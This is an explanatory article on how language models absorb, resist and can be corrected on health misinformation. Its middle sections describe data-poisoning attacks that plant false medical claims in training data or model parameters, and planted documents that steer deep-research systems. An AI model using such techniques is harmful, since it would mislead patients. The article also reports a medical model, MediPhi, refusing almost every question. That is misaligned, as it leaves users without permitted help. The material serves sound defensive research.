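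The researchers still consider the share a better guide than the count. They note that fluoride and magnet therapy had the highest shares, and that none of the three models with public training data denied either claim. They also split the claims into a half with lower shares and a half with higher shares. OLMo, trained on Dolma, averaged 0.33 on the lower half and 0.67 on the higher half. Across six claims, that is a difference of two points, which a single answer changing from denial to support would produce. Alpaca had a larger gap, with averages of 0.5 and 1.5.

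Frequency predicts answers much better when nobody disputes the information. In the first half of the paper, the researchers tested whether models understood medical abbreviations, using 147 pairs of abbreviations and meanings. The correlation between a pair's frequency in the training data and accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.72, depending on the model and the collection. Hardly any web pages deny that "HTN" means hypertension, so nearly every relevant document gives the same meaning. A disputed claim also appears in pages that refute it. For example, a page headed "Do vaccines cause autism?" increases the number of times "vaccines" and "autism" appear together, whichever answer it gives.

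The mathematics experiments in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* suggest that models rarely learn by themselves to discount falsehoods that are consistent with each other. In the main experiments, when every wrong solution followed the same false rule, models of all four sizes gave the correct version slightly less than half of the probability, about what they would have given by matching how often each version appeared in training. In one variant with a different kind of false rule, the correct version got slightly more probability than the false one. Models may also rarely learn by themselves to discount consistent folk theories of illness.

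Training can also change what a model has already learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 separately for each of 24 false statements, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F, using 40,000 invented documents that treated the statement as true. The models usually began to accept a falsehood after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The models then applied the falsehood in related tasks and mostly kept to it when another model argued against them. Falsehoods that contradicted basic science, such as a wrong law of gravity, were much more fragile.

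Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents to see what made them persuasive to models. It made little or no difference whether the documents attributed the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect somewhat, and stating the falsehood clearly and consistently strengthened it. For the more plausible falsehoods, repeating a much smaller set of documents worked as well as using 40,000 different ones.

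Unlike the real web, the invented documents contained no opposing views, and they came at the end of training rather than mixed in with trillions of other tokens. The experiment therefore shows that later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, but not that 46,000 web pages about vaccines and autism would have the same effect. Developers can also use later training to correct false claims. The denials in 85% of answers to direct questions would be hard to explain if models simply copied their training data.

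### Falsehoods planted on purpose

People who want a model to repeat a falsehood can try to add that falsehood to its training data. Alber and colleagues studied this risk in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They added false medical text, written by AI, to the Pile, a public collection of training data. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medically harmful output. Standard tests for medical models did not detect the corrupted ones.

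In a collection the size of Dolma, 0.001% would be 23 million tokens, or 46,000 documents of 500 tokens each. That is also the estimated number of documents in Dolma that support a link between vaccines and autism. The match is a coincidence, and a web page that supports the claim may be mostly about something else. Still, it suggests that ordinary misinformation can reach the scale of a planned attack.

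Standard tests could miss the damage because they cover only a small part of medicine. A model can do well on them and still be wrong about the one drug an attacker targeted. Han, Nebelung and colleagues had already found this with a different method in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024). They altered about 1.1% of a finished model's parameters and tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical statements. The model became more likely to produce the false statements, while its general performance stayed the same.

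Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's answers for harmful content. It compares the medical relationships in an answer with those in a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The check might also flag correct statements, such as those about a newly discovered side effect that isn't yet in the graph, and the 91.9% figure doesn't measure how often this would happen.

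### What a filter would remove

Checking a model's answers addresses the problem only after training. Jia and colleagues also call for better filtering of training data. Filtering can change what a model knows. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, then scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

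Removing false medical claims from training data is much harder than removing all medical text. A filter can recognise medical text by its vocabulary, but a page promoting chelation for autism uses much the same words as a page debunking it. Researchers also have little data for training a filter to tell the two apart. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (Sun, Yim et al., 2025) lists public datasets of medical misinformation, many of which cover only COVID-19. A filter trained on those might not recognise false claims about magnet therapy.

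Leaving out forums altogether would be simpler, since their web addresses often identify them. It would remove some bad advice, including advice phrased in ways that keyword searches miss. But it would leave the commercial sites, blogs and news articles that contained most of the support for the 12 disputed claims.

Filtering out patient forums would also remove much of the language that patients use. Jia and colleagues found that these forums typically supplied only 1% or 2% of the documents explaining a medical abbreviation. For some terms, though, they supplied most of the documents, including 61% for "Abx" (antibiotics) and 56% for "BM" in the sense of breast milk. A model that had never read a forum might misunderstand a mother who asks whether her Abx will get into her BM.

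Removing unsupported medical claims from training data would also remove patients' accounts of side effects. A post saying that a new pill caused dizziness is weak evidence that it did, for the same reasons that a testimonial is weak evidence of a cure. But trials are often too small or too short to detect rare harms, so drug regulators collect reports from patients, as Britain's does through its Yellow Card scheme. Forums also contain descriptions that a doctor might not think of, such as "brain zaps", a common phrase for the electric-shock sensations some people feel when they stop taking antidepressants. A model needs to recognise such a description even when the writer is wrong about the cause.

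Some forum advice comes from clinicians, such as those who answer patients' questions on Reddit's r/AskDocs. Researchers use posts from that forum to test medical models. Question-and-answer forums may also help models do well in exams. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by subject and format and predicted which mixture would best prepare a model for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. That mixture contained more health pages and more question-and-answer forums than the original web pages. However, the researchers chose subjects and formats separately, so the result does not establish that health forums in particular are useful.

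Filters also tend to remove text they weren't meant to. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) describes earlier research that linked filtering C4 to a drop in terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. Jia and colleagues cite the same research as finding that the filter removed a disproportionate amount of some health-related material.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) also offers an argument against filtering at all. The study compared unfiltered web text with five filtered versions. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text if they trained for long enough. The researchers estimate that, for a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would do better only with about 2,000 times as much computation as the largest training runs they cite. They also mainly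 measured how well models predicted ordinary text, which is weak evidence of whether a model would recommend chelation.

Mohri and colleagues accept that enough false statements could teach a model something false, but argue that such statements are rare on the web. For exam questions in medical genetics, they found an average of 2.80 documents supporting the correct answer and 0.23 contradicting it, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Jia and colleagues found far more falsehood because they chose claims that people actively promote, whereas few people campaign against the facts tested in a genetics exam. A filter for health misinformation could therefore target a fairly short list of popular false claims and leave most medical text alone.

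Some exposure to bad text may even make a model easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The models trained on 4chan produced more toxic text at first, but their internal representation of toxicity was clearer, and with a moderate amount of 4chan data the researchers could suppress the toxicity more effectively afterwards. Similarly, a model trained on a lot of quackery might be better at recognising it. The analogy is limited, because insults are usually easier to spot than false claims about fluoride.

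Developers can also edit forum text instead of dropping it. For *FlexOlmo* (2025), a project to build models from separate data sources, researchers searched Reddit for material related to MMLU questions to find academically relevant text, then rewrote what they selected. This selection would probably keep a thread on how antidepressants work but could easily lose one in which people describe how it feels to stop taking them. Rewriting might also replace the patients' own words.

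Filtering individual passages seems more promising for health. Rathi and Radford found that, for the same loss of medical ability, removing medical tokens damaged related knowledge such as biology less than removing whole documents did. They also tried letting the model read the unwanted tokens as context without training it to predict them. On forum posts, this could preserve a patient's account of her symptoms while keeping the model from learning to repeat her claim that magnets cured them. They did not test this on false claims, and someone would still have to decide which sentences are false. Developers could also keep every document and label its source.

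## Training a model to learn more from reliable sources

Labelling each document would keep patients' own words in the training data, but it would improve a model's answers only if the model learned more from the better sources. Source weighting means giving a claim more or less weight according to how reliable its source is. The idea that a language model could learn to do this from ordinary training dates from 2023, when Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues released the first version of *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). Their experiment used famous people and random strings of letters, but the design is easier to follow with drugs.

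### Two tags, one of them reliable

Suppose a model has already learned what common drugs do and then trains on text that refers to some drugs only by made-up codes. Short notes match each code to a drug, and every note starts with one of two meaningless tags. Questions and answers about the coded drugs appear in separate documents.

| Stage | Note | Question and answer in another document |
|---|---|---|
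| One | kwvmtr vek ibuprofen | What does vek relieve? Pain |
| One | hjqbls zub insulin | What does zub treat? Hay fever |
| Two | kwvmtr pim warfarin | None |
| Two | hjqbls tol penicillin | None |

In stage one, notes that start with "kwvmtr" always fit the answers, and notes that start with "hjqbls" never do. For example, a "hjqbls" note says that the code zub stands for insulin, but an answer says that zub treats hay fever, which insulin doesn't. Stage two contains only notes about new codes, and nothing contradicts any of them. A "kwvmtr" note says which drug pim stands for, and a "hjqbls" note does the same for tol. The experimenter then asks what pim prevents (blood clots) and what tol treats (bacterial infections). A model that learned equally from both notes would do equally well on both questions. If it does better on pim, stage one has changed how much it learns from each kind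 of note.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found this effect using facts about people instead of drugs. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on text about 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, such as when they were born and what they did. In stage one, 1,000 people had notes with the reliable tag and another 1,000 had notes with the unreliable tag. Stage two introduced 320 new people for each tag. Over 20 repeats with fresh tags and aliases, the model answered questions about the new people better when their notes carried the reliable tag. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned something about how to learn from training that nobody had designed to teach it.

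The model learned to predict the text of both kinds of note equally well, and the difference appeared only when it had to use a note to answer a question. Stage two also gave it no reason to prefer either tag, since that stage had no questions for the notes to help answer.

The same effect appeared in Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, in a second dataset about films and books, and in a model that recognizes handwritten digits. But the effect was small and had several limits that matter for medicine.

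In the Pythia family, the effect first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters, partly because smaller models store too little information about the people. It was clear only when the real name came last in the note, as in "kwvmtr vek ibuprofen". Models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and medical prose uses both orders.

The researchers also tested a third tag, which the model had not seen in stage one. Strangely, when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on notes with the new tag than on notes with the reliable one. They could not explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they merged the two stages into one. Stage one may have mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag. If the same thing happened with websites, a new supplement shop's site might get as much credit as an established medical journal.

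In this experiment, a tag counted as reliable if its notes agreed with the rest of the training text, whether or not that text was true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could therefore learn to rely on conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings because they seem consistent. For example, a site claiming that fluoride causes cancer would agree with most of the Dolma documents that take a side on the question.

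### How a tag could change what the model learns

One proposed explanation, gradient alignment, concerns the small adjustments that make up training. The gradient for a piece of text is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, describing how the penalty would change if that parameter moved. Training on the text moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the penalty. If *g* is the gradient for a note, *h* the gradient for a related question and η the step size, one step of training on the note changes the penalty on the question by about −η(*g* · *h*), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

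Suppose a model has two parameters, a note has gradient (1, 0) and the step size is 0.1. Learning the note lowers the penalty on a question by about 0.08 if the question's gradient is (0.8, 0.6), but by only about 0.01 if it is (0.1, 0.99). The model learns the note in both cases, but it gets much better at the question only in the first.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that stage one makes notes with the reliable tag more aligned with their questions, in this sense, than notes with the unreliable tag. Alignment for the unreliable tag would have pushed the model towards wrong answers. They measured the gradients for the stage-two notes and questions before the model had trained on any of them, and found closer alignment for the reliable tag. A second measure, the squared distance between the gradients, showed either no difference or a smaller distance for the unreliable tag, probably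 because the gradients for the reliable tag were larger overall.

Training on small random batches of text is thought to favour states in which gradients agree, which may explain the effect. The effect weakened as the researchers made the batches larger, and effectively disappeared when each step used nearly all the data. However, the model also got worse at everything else, so the test doesn't settle whether this explanation is right.

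The other proposed explanation is selective retrieval. The model may store notes with different tags slightly differently in its parameters. In stage one, retrieving information from where the reliable notes are stored leads to right answers, so the model learns to do that more often. New notes with the reliable tag are then stored in the same place, which makes the model more likely to retrieve them too.

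To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which tag had introduced the alias from the model's internal activity while it answered a question. The classifier failed with the standard word order. The model therefore probably wasn't recalling the tag and using it to judge reliability, although it might still have relied more on information stored in one place than in another. A medical model that favoured good sources in this way might be unable to identify them for a patient.

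*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers another interpretation, that the model infers a source is reliable because this would explain the answers it saw. The tags might similarly have come to mean "is" and "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried those words as tags, without stage one. The "is" notes did better when the researchers asked for names but not when they asked about people's lives, so this interpretation explains only part of the result.

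### Web addresses in front of documents

Metadata conditioning means pretraining with a label, such as the web address, placed before each document. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used it to help models learn faster from real web pages. Their method, MeCo, puts a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document for the first 90% of training and omits it for the last 10%. The model receives the label as input but isn't trained to predict it.

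The unlabelled stretch at the end of training prepares the model for users, who do not type a web address before their questions. When Gao and colleagues kept the labels throughout training and then tested without them, the model scored 28.8% on a set of difficult school science questions, against 42.7% for an ordinary model. With the unlabelled stretch, a model of 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. They trained only one model for each setting, but the method helped at sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on three collections of web text.

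They also tried replacing the addresses with meaningless codes. From this and from tests with labels giving a page's topic, they concluded that the label mainly serves to group documents by source. It therefore doesn't have to identify a site as a government health agency's, as long as the site's pages share the same label.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a larger reduction in training data with full web addresses. Their model, with 1.5 billion parameters, needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary one trained on 100 billion. Labelling each page with a quality score did not help, and combining the scores with addresses cancelled the benefit. The researchers could not reproduce the MeCo result, possibly because they used different data, models and tests.

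The benefit of addresses also appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples. When the prompt contained only the question, the average was 46.9% with addresses in training and 46.7% without. Fan and colleagues cite an experiment with artificial languages in which labels made models worse on short prompts. These results are a poor sign for health advice, since few patients include worked examples with their questions.

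Later in 2025, the same group revised its finding on quality scores in a follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), which used a finer scale. The original scores had only three levels in the data the group used. Scores on a scale from 25 to 50 saved about as much training as web addresses did.

| Label before each document | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
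| Domain only, such as en.wikipedia.org | 47.2% |
| Rest of the address only | 46.9% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, finer scale | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, open-ended descriptions | 47.3% |

These averages all lie within about a point of each other, and none of the nine tests measures which source a model relies on. The quality score estimates how educational a page is, based on ratings from a language model. It doesn't measure whether the page is true, so a clearly written lesson claiming that chelation cures autism could score well.

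### Learning who says what

Labels can make a model better at predicting text without making it better at choosing between sources. Suppose that, of the hundred passages about putting butter on a burn, the seventy saying it "helps" are forum posts and the thirty saying it "makes it worse" come from government health sites. With labels, a model can predict "helps" after a forum's address and "makes it worse" after a health agency's, which cuts its lowest possible penalty from about 0.61 to zero.

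The model has then learned what each source says, but the penalty did not depend on which source was right. When MeCo drops the labels for the last 10% of training, the passages are still split 70 to 30, so the best prediction for an unlabelled question is again "helps", with a probability of 70%.

A developer could get the other answer by putting the health agency's web address before every user's question. On one set of common-sense questions, Gao and colleagues' model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address, 53.6% with 4chan's and 54.7% with no address. But invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also improved its answers, so an address seems to lead the model to produce a certain kind of text, whether or not the source exists.

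*URLs Help, Topics Guide* includes a small test on health. The researchers gave their models 50 openings on health topics, such as "Common causes of balance problems in older people include", and had GPT-4o score the continuations from 1 to 10. The model trained with topic labels averaged 8.01 without a label and 8.26 with a label for health articles. The average rose to 9.07 when the researchers exaggerated the label's influence. To do this, they computed the model's score for each possible next token with and without the label, then moved each score 1.5 times as far from its unlabelled value as the label alone would.

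The grader considered coherence, relevance and reasonableness as well as correctness, so the improvement may come more from style than from accuracy. Exaggerating a label can also make answers worse. When the label was for fashion blogs and the setting was much stronger, the model said that Julius Caesar was assassinated because he wore too much jewellery.

The most relevant test that Gao and colleagues ran is TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 38.5%, compared with 35.2% for an ordinary one. But an ordinary model reached 37.8% when they trained it on either more text or better-selected text, so the label may have helped only by making training more efficient.

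Weighting the documents would directly affect which source the model follows. During training, the developer multiplies the penalty on each passage by a number that reflects its source, which works much like showing some passages more often. If the government passages about butter have a weight of *w* and the forum posts a weight of 1, the model minimizes its total penalty by giving "makes it worse" a probability of 30*w*/(30*w* + 70). This is above one half when *w* is above 70/30, or about 2.3.

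Reasonable-looking weights can fall short of that. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that ranks health search results, weighting government pages at 0.90 and user-generated content at 0.40. The paper presents these weights as assumptions and uses them only for search. If a developer used them in training, the thirty government passages would count for 27 and the seventy forum posts for 28, so "helps" would still be slightly ahead. Enough repetition can outweigh any fixed weight. Removing duplicate text before applying the weights would help, but the same claim in different words would remain.

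### What nobody has tried on medical text

No published study appears to have trained a language model on medical text labelled or weighted by the reliability of its source and then checked which claims the model repeats. The relevant work from 2026 mostly measures the problem. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found that 13 models hardly distinguished between reliable and unreliable news sites named in a prompt. They released about 280,000 questions that developers could use to train this skill, but left the training to future work. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy in models, predicts that such training will be difficult because a model may memorise the sources used in training.

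Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained models on documents about thousands of tagged statements. The models then usually accepted new statements in the same tag, including false ones, which suggests that models can learn to trust a tag heavily.

Several steps between these experiments and a trustworthy medical model remain untested:

- **Real documents.** The notes in the tag experiment were a few words long, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that trying real training data is an important next step. The documents that Slocum and colleagues used were more realistic, and naming a respected source in them made little difference, but nothing in them let the model learn which institutions were usually right.
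- **Sources that disagree.** In stage two of the tag experiment, no two notes conflicted. A medical model would have to learn more from one systematic review than from hundreds of posts that contradict it.
- **Later training.** Nobody has checked whether a preference for reliable sources would survive fine-tuning and preference tuning.
- **Questions without labels.** The preference would have to show in answers to short questions from people who name no source, or who name a bad one.
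- **Size.** The largest models in the tag and address experiments had 7 and 8 billion parameters. Since the tag effect grew with size in the Pythia models, it might be stronger in today's much larger chatbots.

Researchers could test some of this by running a version of the main tag experiment with drugs and invented clinics. One run of the original took about six hours on a single graphics processor, and the new version would take about the same. A more realistic test would be to pretrain two small models on the same web text, one with labels and one without, and then ask both about the 12 disputed claims that Jia and colleagues studied. Some of the questions should assume the claim is true. If the labelled model supported the claims less often, that would be the first direct evidence that labels help with lay health claims.

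### Good websites with bad pages

Even if all of these steps worked, a domain would be a poor guide to the reliability of any single claim on it. PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, holds both trials with thousands of patients and reports on a single patient. Reddit hosts doctors who answer questions and people who promote detox diets. Respectable sites also carry advice that later turned out to be wrong. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) used a catalogue of 395 medical practices that were standard until randomised trials overturned them. Giving forums a low weight would also have counted against the cyclist who was partly right about 1,000 mg vitamin C tablets.

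*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of how models weigh spiritual and scientific testimony, describes a core limitation of rating whole sources, which is that a source's reliability depends on the claim. Ashkinaze and colleagues make the same point about their own ratings. They note that Drugs.com is more credible on drugs than on films, but that nobody has large-scale data on how reliable each source is for each kind of claim.

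The tag experiment shows how this could go wrong. In one version, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the reliable tag right for only 95% of people and the unreliable tag wrong for only 95%. Some notes with the reliable tag therefore contradicted the questions and answers about the same person, while some with the unreliable tag agreed with them. The model still absorbed the contradicted notes more than the supported ones. A careful reader would have done the opposite, because several answers about a person are better evidence than a tag's overall accuracy. A medical model that did the same would tend to repeat a good hospital's occasional mistakes even when the trials contradicted them.

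A source's record is still useful when a model has little else to go on. If 95% of the claims on one site are right and 60% of those on another, a reader who knows nothing more should prefer the first. The experiment is a reason not to let the source label override other evidence, but it doesn't justify the common practice of discarding it.

Labels can also be more precise than a domain. A full address often identifies the specific Reddit forum, and *Beyond URLs* found that full addresses worked somewhat better than domains alone. For research papers, the type of study would be a more informative label than the name of the archive. PubMed already records this for many studies, so a developer could label a paper as a randomised trial or a case report with very little extra work.

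The most precise label would be a grade for the evidence behind each claim. Tayebi Arasteh tested whether 22 open models, some of them built for medicine, already represented such grades internally. A simple classifier could partly recover a claim's grade from the models' internal activity, with a median score of 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When asked to state the grade, the models did no better than chance. Much of what the classifier detected was wording, and the classifier did not carry over to new topics, so the models may have recognised the typical wording of well-supported claims.

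Tayebi Arasteh did not train the models further, so they might still be able to learn to state the grades. *Beyond URLs* describes a training method that might suit the task. The researchers put some labels after the document instead of before it, so that the model had to predict them from what it had just read. This reduced the training text needed by up to about 20%. If the labels were evidence grades, the model would get practice at judging how well a claim is supported, and it could then apply that skill to a site it had never seen.

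Getting enough graded examples for this training is difficult. Of the 20,611 graded claims in Tayebi Arasteh's collection, 19,870 come from an automatic ranking of trials by how rigorous they appeared, and only 346 come from the recommendations of expert panels. These claims may be enough to fine-tune a model, but labelling the health pages in a web collection would require an automatic grader. That grader could make the same mistake as the models and give high grades to pages that only sound like good research.

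## How models choose between a forum post and a clinical document

Chatbots often answer from documents retrieved by a search, and most of these documents come with a web address or a letterhead. The model therefore doesn't have to rely on its training to identify the source. Several research teams have tested how models use this information by giving them documents that were wrong or disagreed with each other, and varying the apparent author.

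### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ran the most tightly controlled of these tests. If a model learned in training that butter is bad for burns, it may choose a hospital's advice for that reason and not because of the source, so they asked only about invented people, buildings and events. They made 7,440 pairs of tables that differ in one detail, such as a date of birth, with both versions equally plausible. They also invented the sources, which were government agencies and newspapers in fictional places, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. They then had thirteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, choose between the two versions.

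The researchers' source preference score is the probability a model gives answer A when the tables name their sources, minus the probability it gives A when they don't. Suppose table A says a fictional woman was born in 1961 and table B says 1964. Without sources, a model gives A a probability of 0.55, perhaps only because A comes first. When the tables name a civil registry as the source of A and a social media user as the source of B, the probability rises to 0.70. The score is 0.70 − 0.55, or 0.15 in favour of the registry. The subtraction removes any preference for A that the model had without the sources. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

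All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one marked "No source available". In the overall ranking, government agencies came first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Follower count is a poor guide to the quality of health advice, since a supplement seller can have millions of followers. An academic title gave a person's claim only a small advantage.

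Asking a model which sources it finds credible is an unreliable way to learn which ones it will favor. When Schuster and colleagues asked directly, the models' answers usually agreed with their earlier choices between tables, but significantly contradicted those choices in 38 of 195 comparisons. The researchers also added the option "Can't be answered", which was arguably the right response because nothing in the tables settled the matter. Most models gave it little probability, averaging below 2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

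### One post, shown twice

Schuster and colleagues next set one government table against two social media sources that agreed with each other. They presented the social media side in three ways and measured how much the preference score changed from its value with one source on each side.

| Social media side | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
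| One table with both users named above it | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media version of the table whenever it appeared twice, even if one user had posted both copies. They stayed with the government version when the social media table appeared once under two names. In the example of the invented woman, a 30-point change would turn a score of 0.15 for the registry into −0.15.

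The models responded strongly to a second copy of a claim from the same person and only weakly to the same claim from a second person. A careful reader would do almost the reverse, giving some weight to the second person and none to the copy. The error is like counting a passage about vitamin C twice because it appears on two websites.

Repetition bias was strongest when neither claim had a named source, but models still usually preferred a repeated claim without a source to a sourced claim that appeared once. People also tend to find a statement more accurate if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes an earlier study that found this effect in an old OpenAI model, but questions whether it carries over to newer ones.

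Extra documents had much less influence in a more realistic test. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, studied "deep research" systems, which search the web in many steps and then write a report. The researchers planted documents supporting a false conclusion among the material the systems could find. A single planted document put the conclusion into 54.7% of reports on average, and adding more did not consistently increase that share.

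The difference may come from how much other material contradicted the planted documents. In the table experiment, the two sides began evenly matched, so a second copy could change the outcome. Some of the false conclusions in the research test concerned methods or results that do not exist, which real web pages seldom contradict. A system that finds no contradicting documents may need only one document to accept a claim. Popular health claims fall somewhere in between, since many pages refute some of them but few refute others, such as the claim that magnets help arthritis.

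### Training a model to ignore the copies

Schuster and colleagues tried telling the models that simple repetition should not influence their choice. This weakened the bias, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. They took Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study, and used a frozen copy of it as a "teacher" and a trainable copy as a "student". The teacher saw each table once. The student saw the same pair, sometimes with one table repeated, and the training penalised it for departing from the teacher's probabilities:

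penalty = 0.2 × *D*(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher, student with repetition)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they match. Suppose the teacher gives the registry's answer a probability of 0.70, but the student gives it 0.40 because the rival post appears twice. Then *D* is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18. This part of the penalty disappears only if the student returns to 0.70, as if the second copy were not there.

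The training examples used newspapers and private individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media users, so the student could not succeed by memorising types of source. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when a government agency's claim competed with an unsourced one. The student kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. When the competing claim came from a social media user, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the agency grew slightly.

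This result is promising, but it comes from one small model that had to pick between two answers with no room to reason. The copies were also identical, so a simple program could have deleted them. Copied health claims usually change a little as they spread, and Schuster and colleagues did not test whether the training helps with paraphrases. The training also doesn't improve the ranking itself, because the student learns to keep the teacher's preferences, including any that are wrong.

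### False advice in discharge notes and on Reddit

A team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, ran a much larger test with medical claims and published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, which reprints a Lancet commentary, reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Mount Sinai's own statement, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions only nine models and more than a million prompts. Most press reports use the larger totals.

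The team drew its false claims from three sources. Doctors took real hospital discharge notes, which tell patients how to look after themselves at home, and added one false recommendation to each. One such addition was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk. The team also collected 140 health rumours from Reddit and used 300 short invented cases that doctors had checked. It presented each claim once with a neutral prompt and ten times with a named type of bad argument, such as an appeal to authority.

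With neutral prompts, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the rate was 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the Reddit rumours. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of false claims overall, while the weakest model accepted more than 60%. Models with additional medical training usually did worse than general-purpose ones. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the differences between types of material are now more informative than the overall rate.

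Claiming a doctor's support had a surprisingly small effect. Science-Based Medicine, a medical website, reports that acceptance rose from 32% to 35% when the prompt included a senior clinician's supposed endorsement of the claim, and to 34% when it included a warning of serious consequences for ignoring the claim. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) quotes a version of the endorsement prompt in which the user claims to be the clinician.

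Even the three-point rise may not be entirely due to the doctor. In Science-Based Medicine's examples, the question in the neutral prompt is whether a recommendation contains anything incorrect, while the question in the authority prompt is whether the statement is correct. Jia and colleagues had already found that a question's form can change a model's answer a great deal.

Saying that many people supported a claim had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. It reduced acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, to about one claim in eight. Similarly, the models that followed whichever table appeared twice were little affected by a second name above a single table. In both studies, repeating a claim made models much more likely to accept it, but saying that it had more supporters did little to help. Unlike plain repetition, phrases such as "everyone knows" often come before a debunking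 in the text that models learn from, which may be why they lower acceptance.

It is unclear whether the drop is an improvement. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, every prompt contained misinformation, so a model that rejected everything would have scored a perfect 0%. One medical model, MediPhi, did score 0% by refusing to answer almost every question. Mentioning that many people believe a claim might also make models reject sound claims, such as that smoking causes cancer.

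### Was it the clinical style?

The Mount Sinai results are usually read as showing that clinical language misleads models. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said that for these models, how a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* reports that models failed 9% of the time on a claim in casual language and 46% of the time on the "exact same claim" in clinical language.

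But the claims were not the same. The Reddit set contained rumours already in circulation, and the discharge notes contained advice that doctors had made up for the study. Only two of the four combinations needed to judge the effect of style have figures:

| | In a forum post | In a discharge note |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rumour | 8.9% accepted | No figure |
| Newly invented advice | No figure | 46.1% accepted |

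The study would have produced the same results if style had no effect and models accepted 8.9% of rumours and 46.1% of new advice wherever these appeared. There are good reasons to expect models to accept new advice more often. Fact-checkers have often debunked the popular rumours, and models can learn from those pages, but nobody has written a rebuttal of advice that a doctor recently invented. Cold milk sounds harmless, and it was once a common remedy for ulcers. A false sentence in a long and otherwise accurate note is also harder to spot than a rumour that is the main claim of a post.

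The 300 invented cases are also evidence that style isn't the full explanation. They were clinical scenarios too, but models accepted few of the false claims in them.

Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence that presentation matters, because they kept the false conclusion the same and changed only the document around it. They varied the document's style (research paper, news article, blog or social media post) and the authority of the institution it named. Both made a substantial difference to how often reports adopted the conclusion. Presentation may therefore explain part of the gap in the Mount Sinai study, although Zhu and colleagues used general research questions and the effect might differ for health claims.

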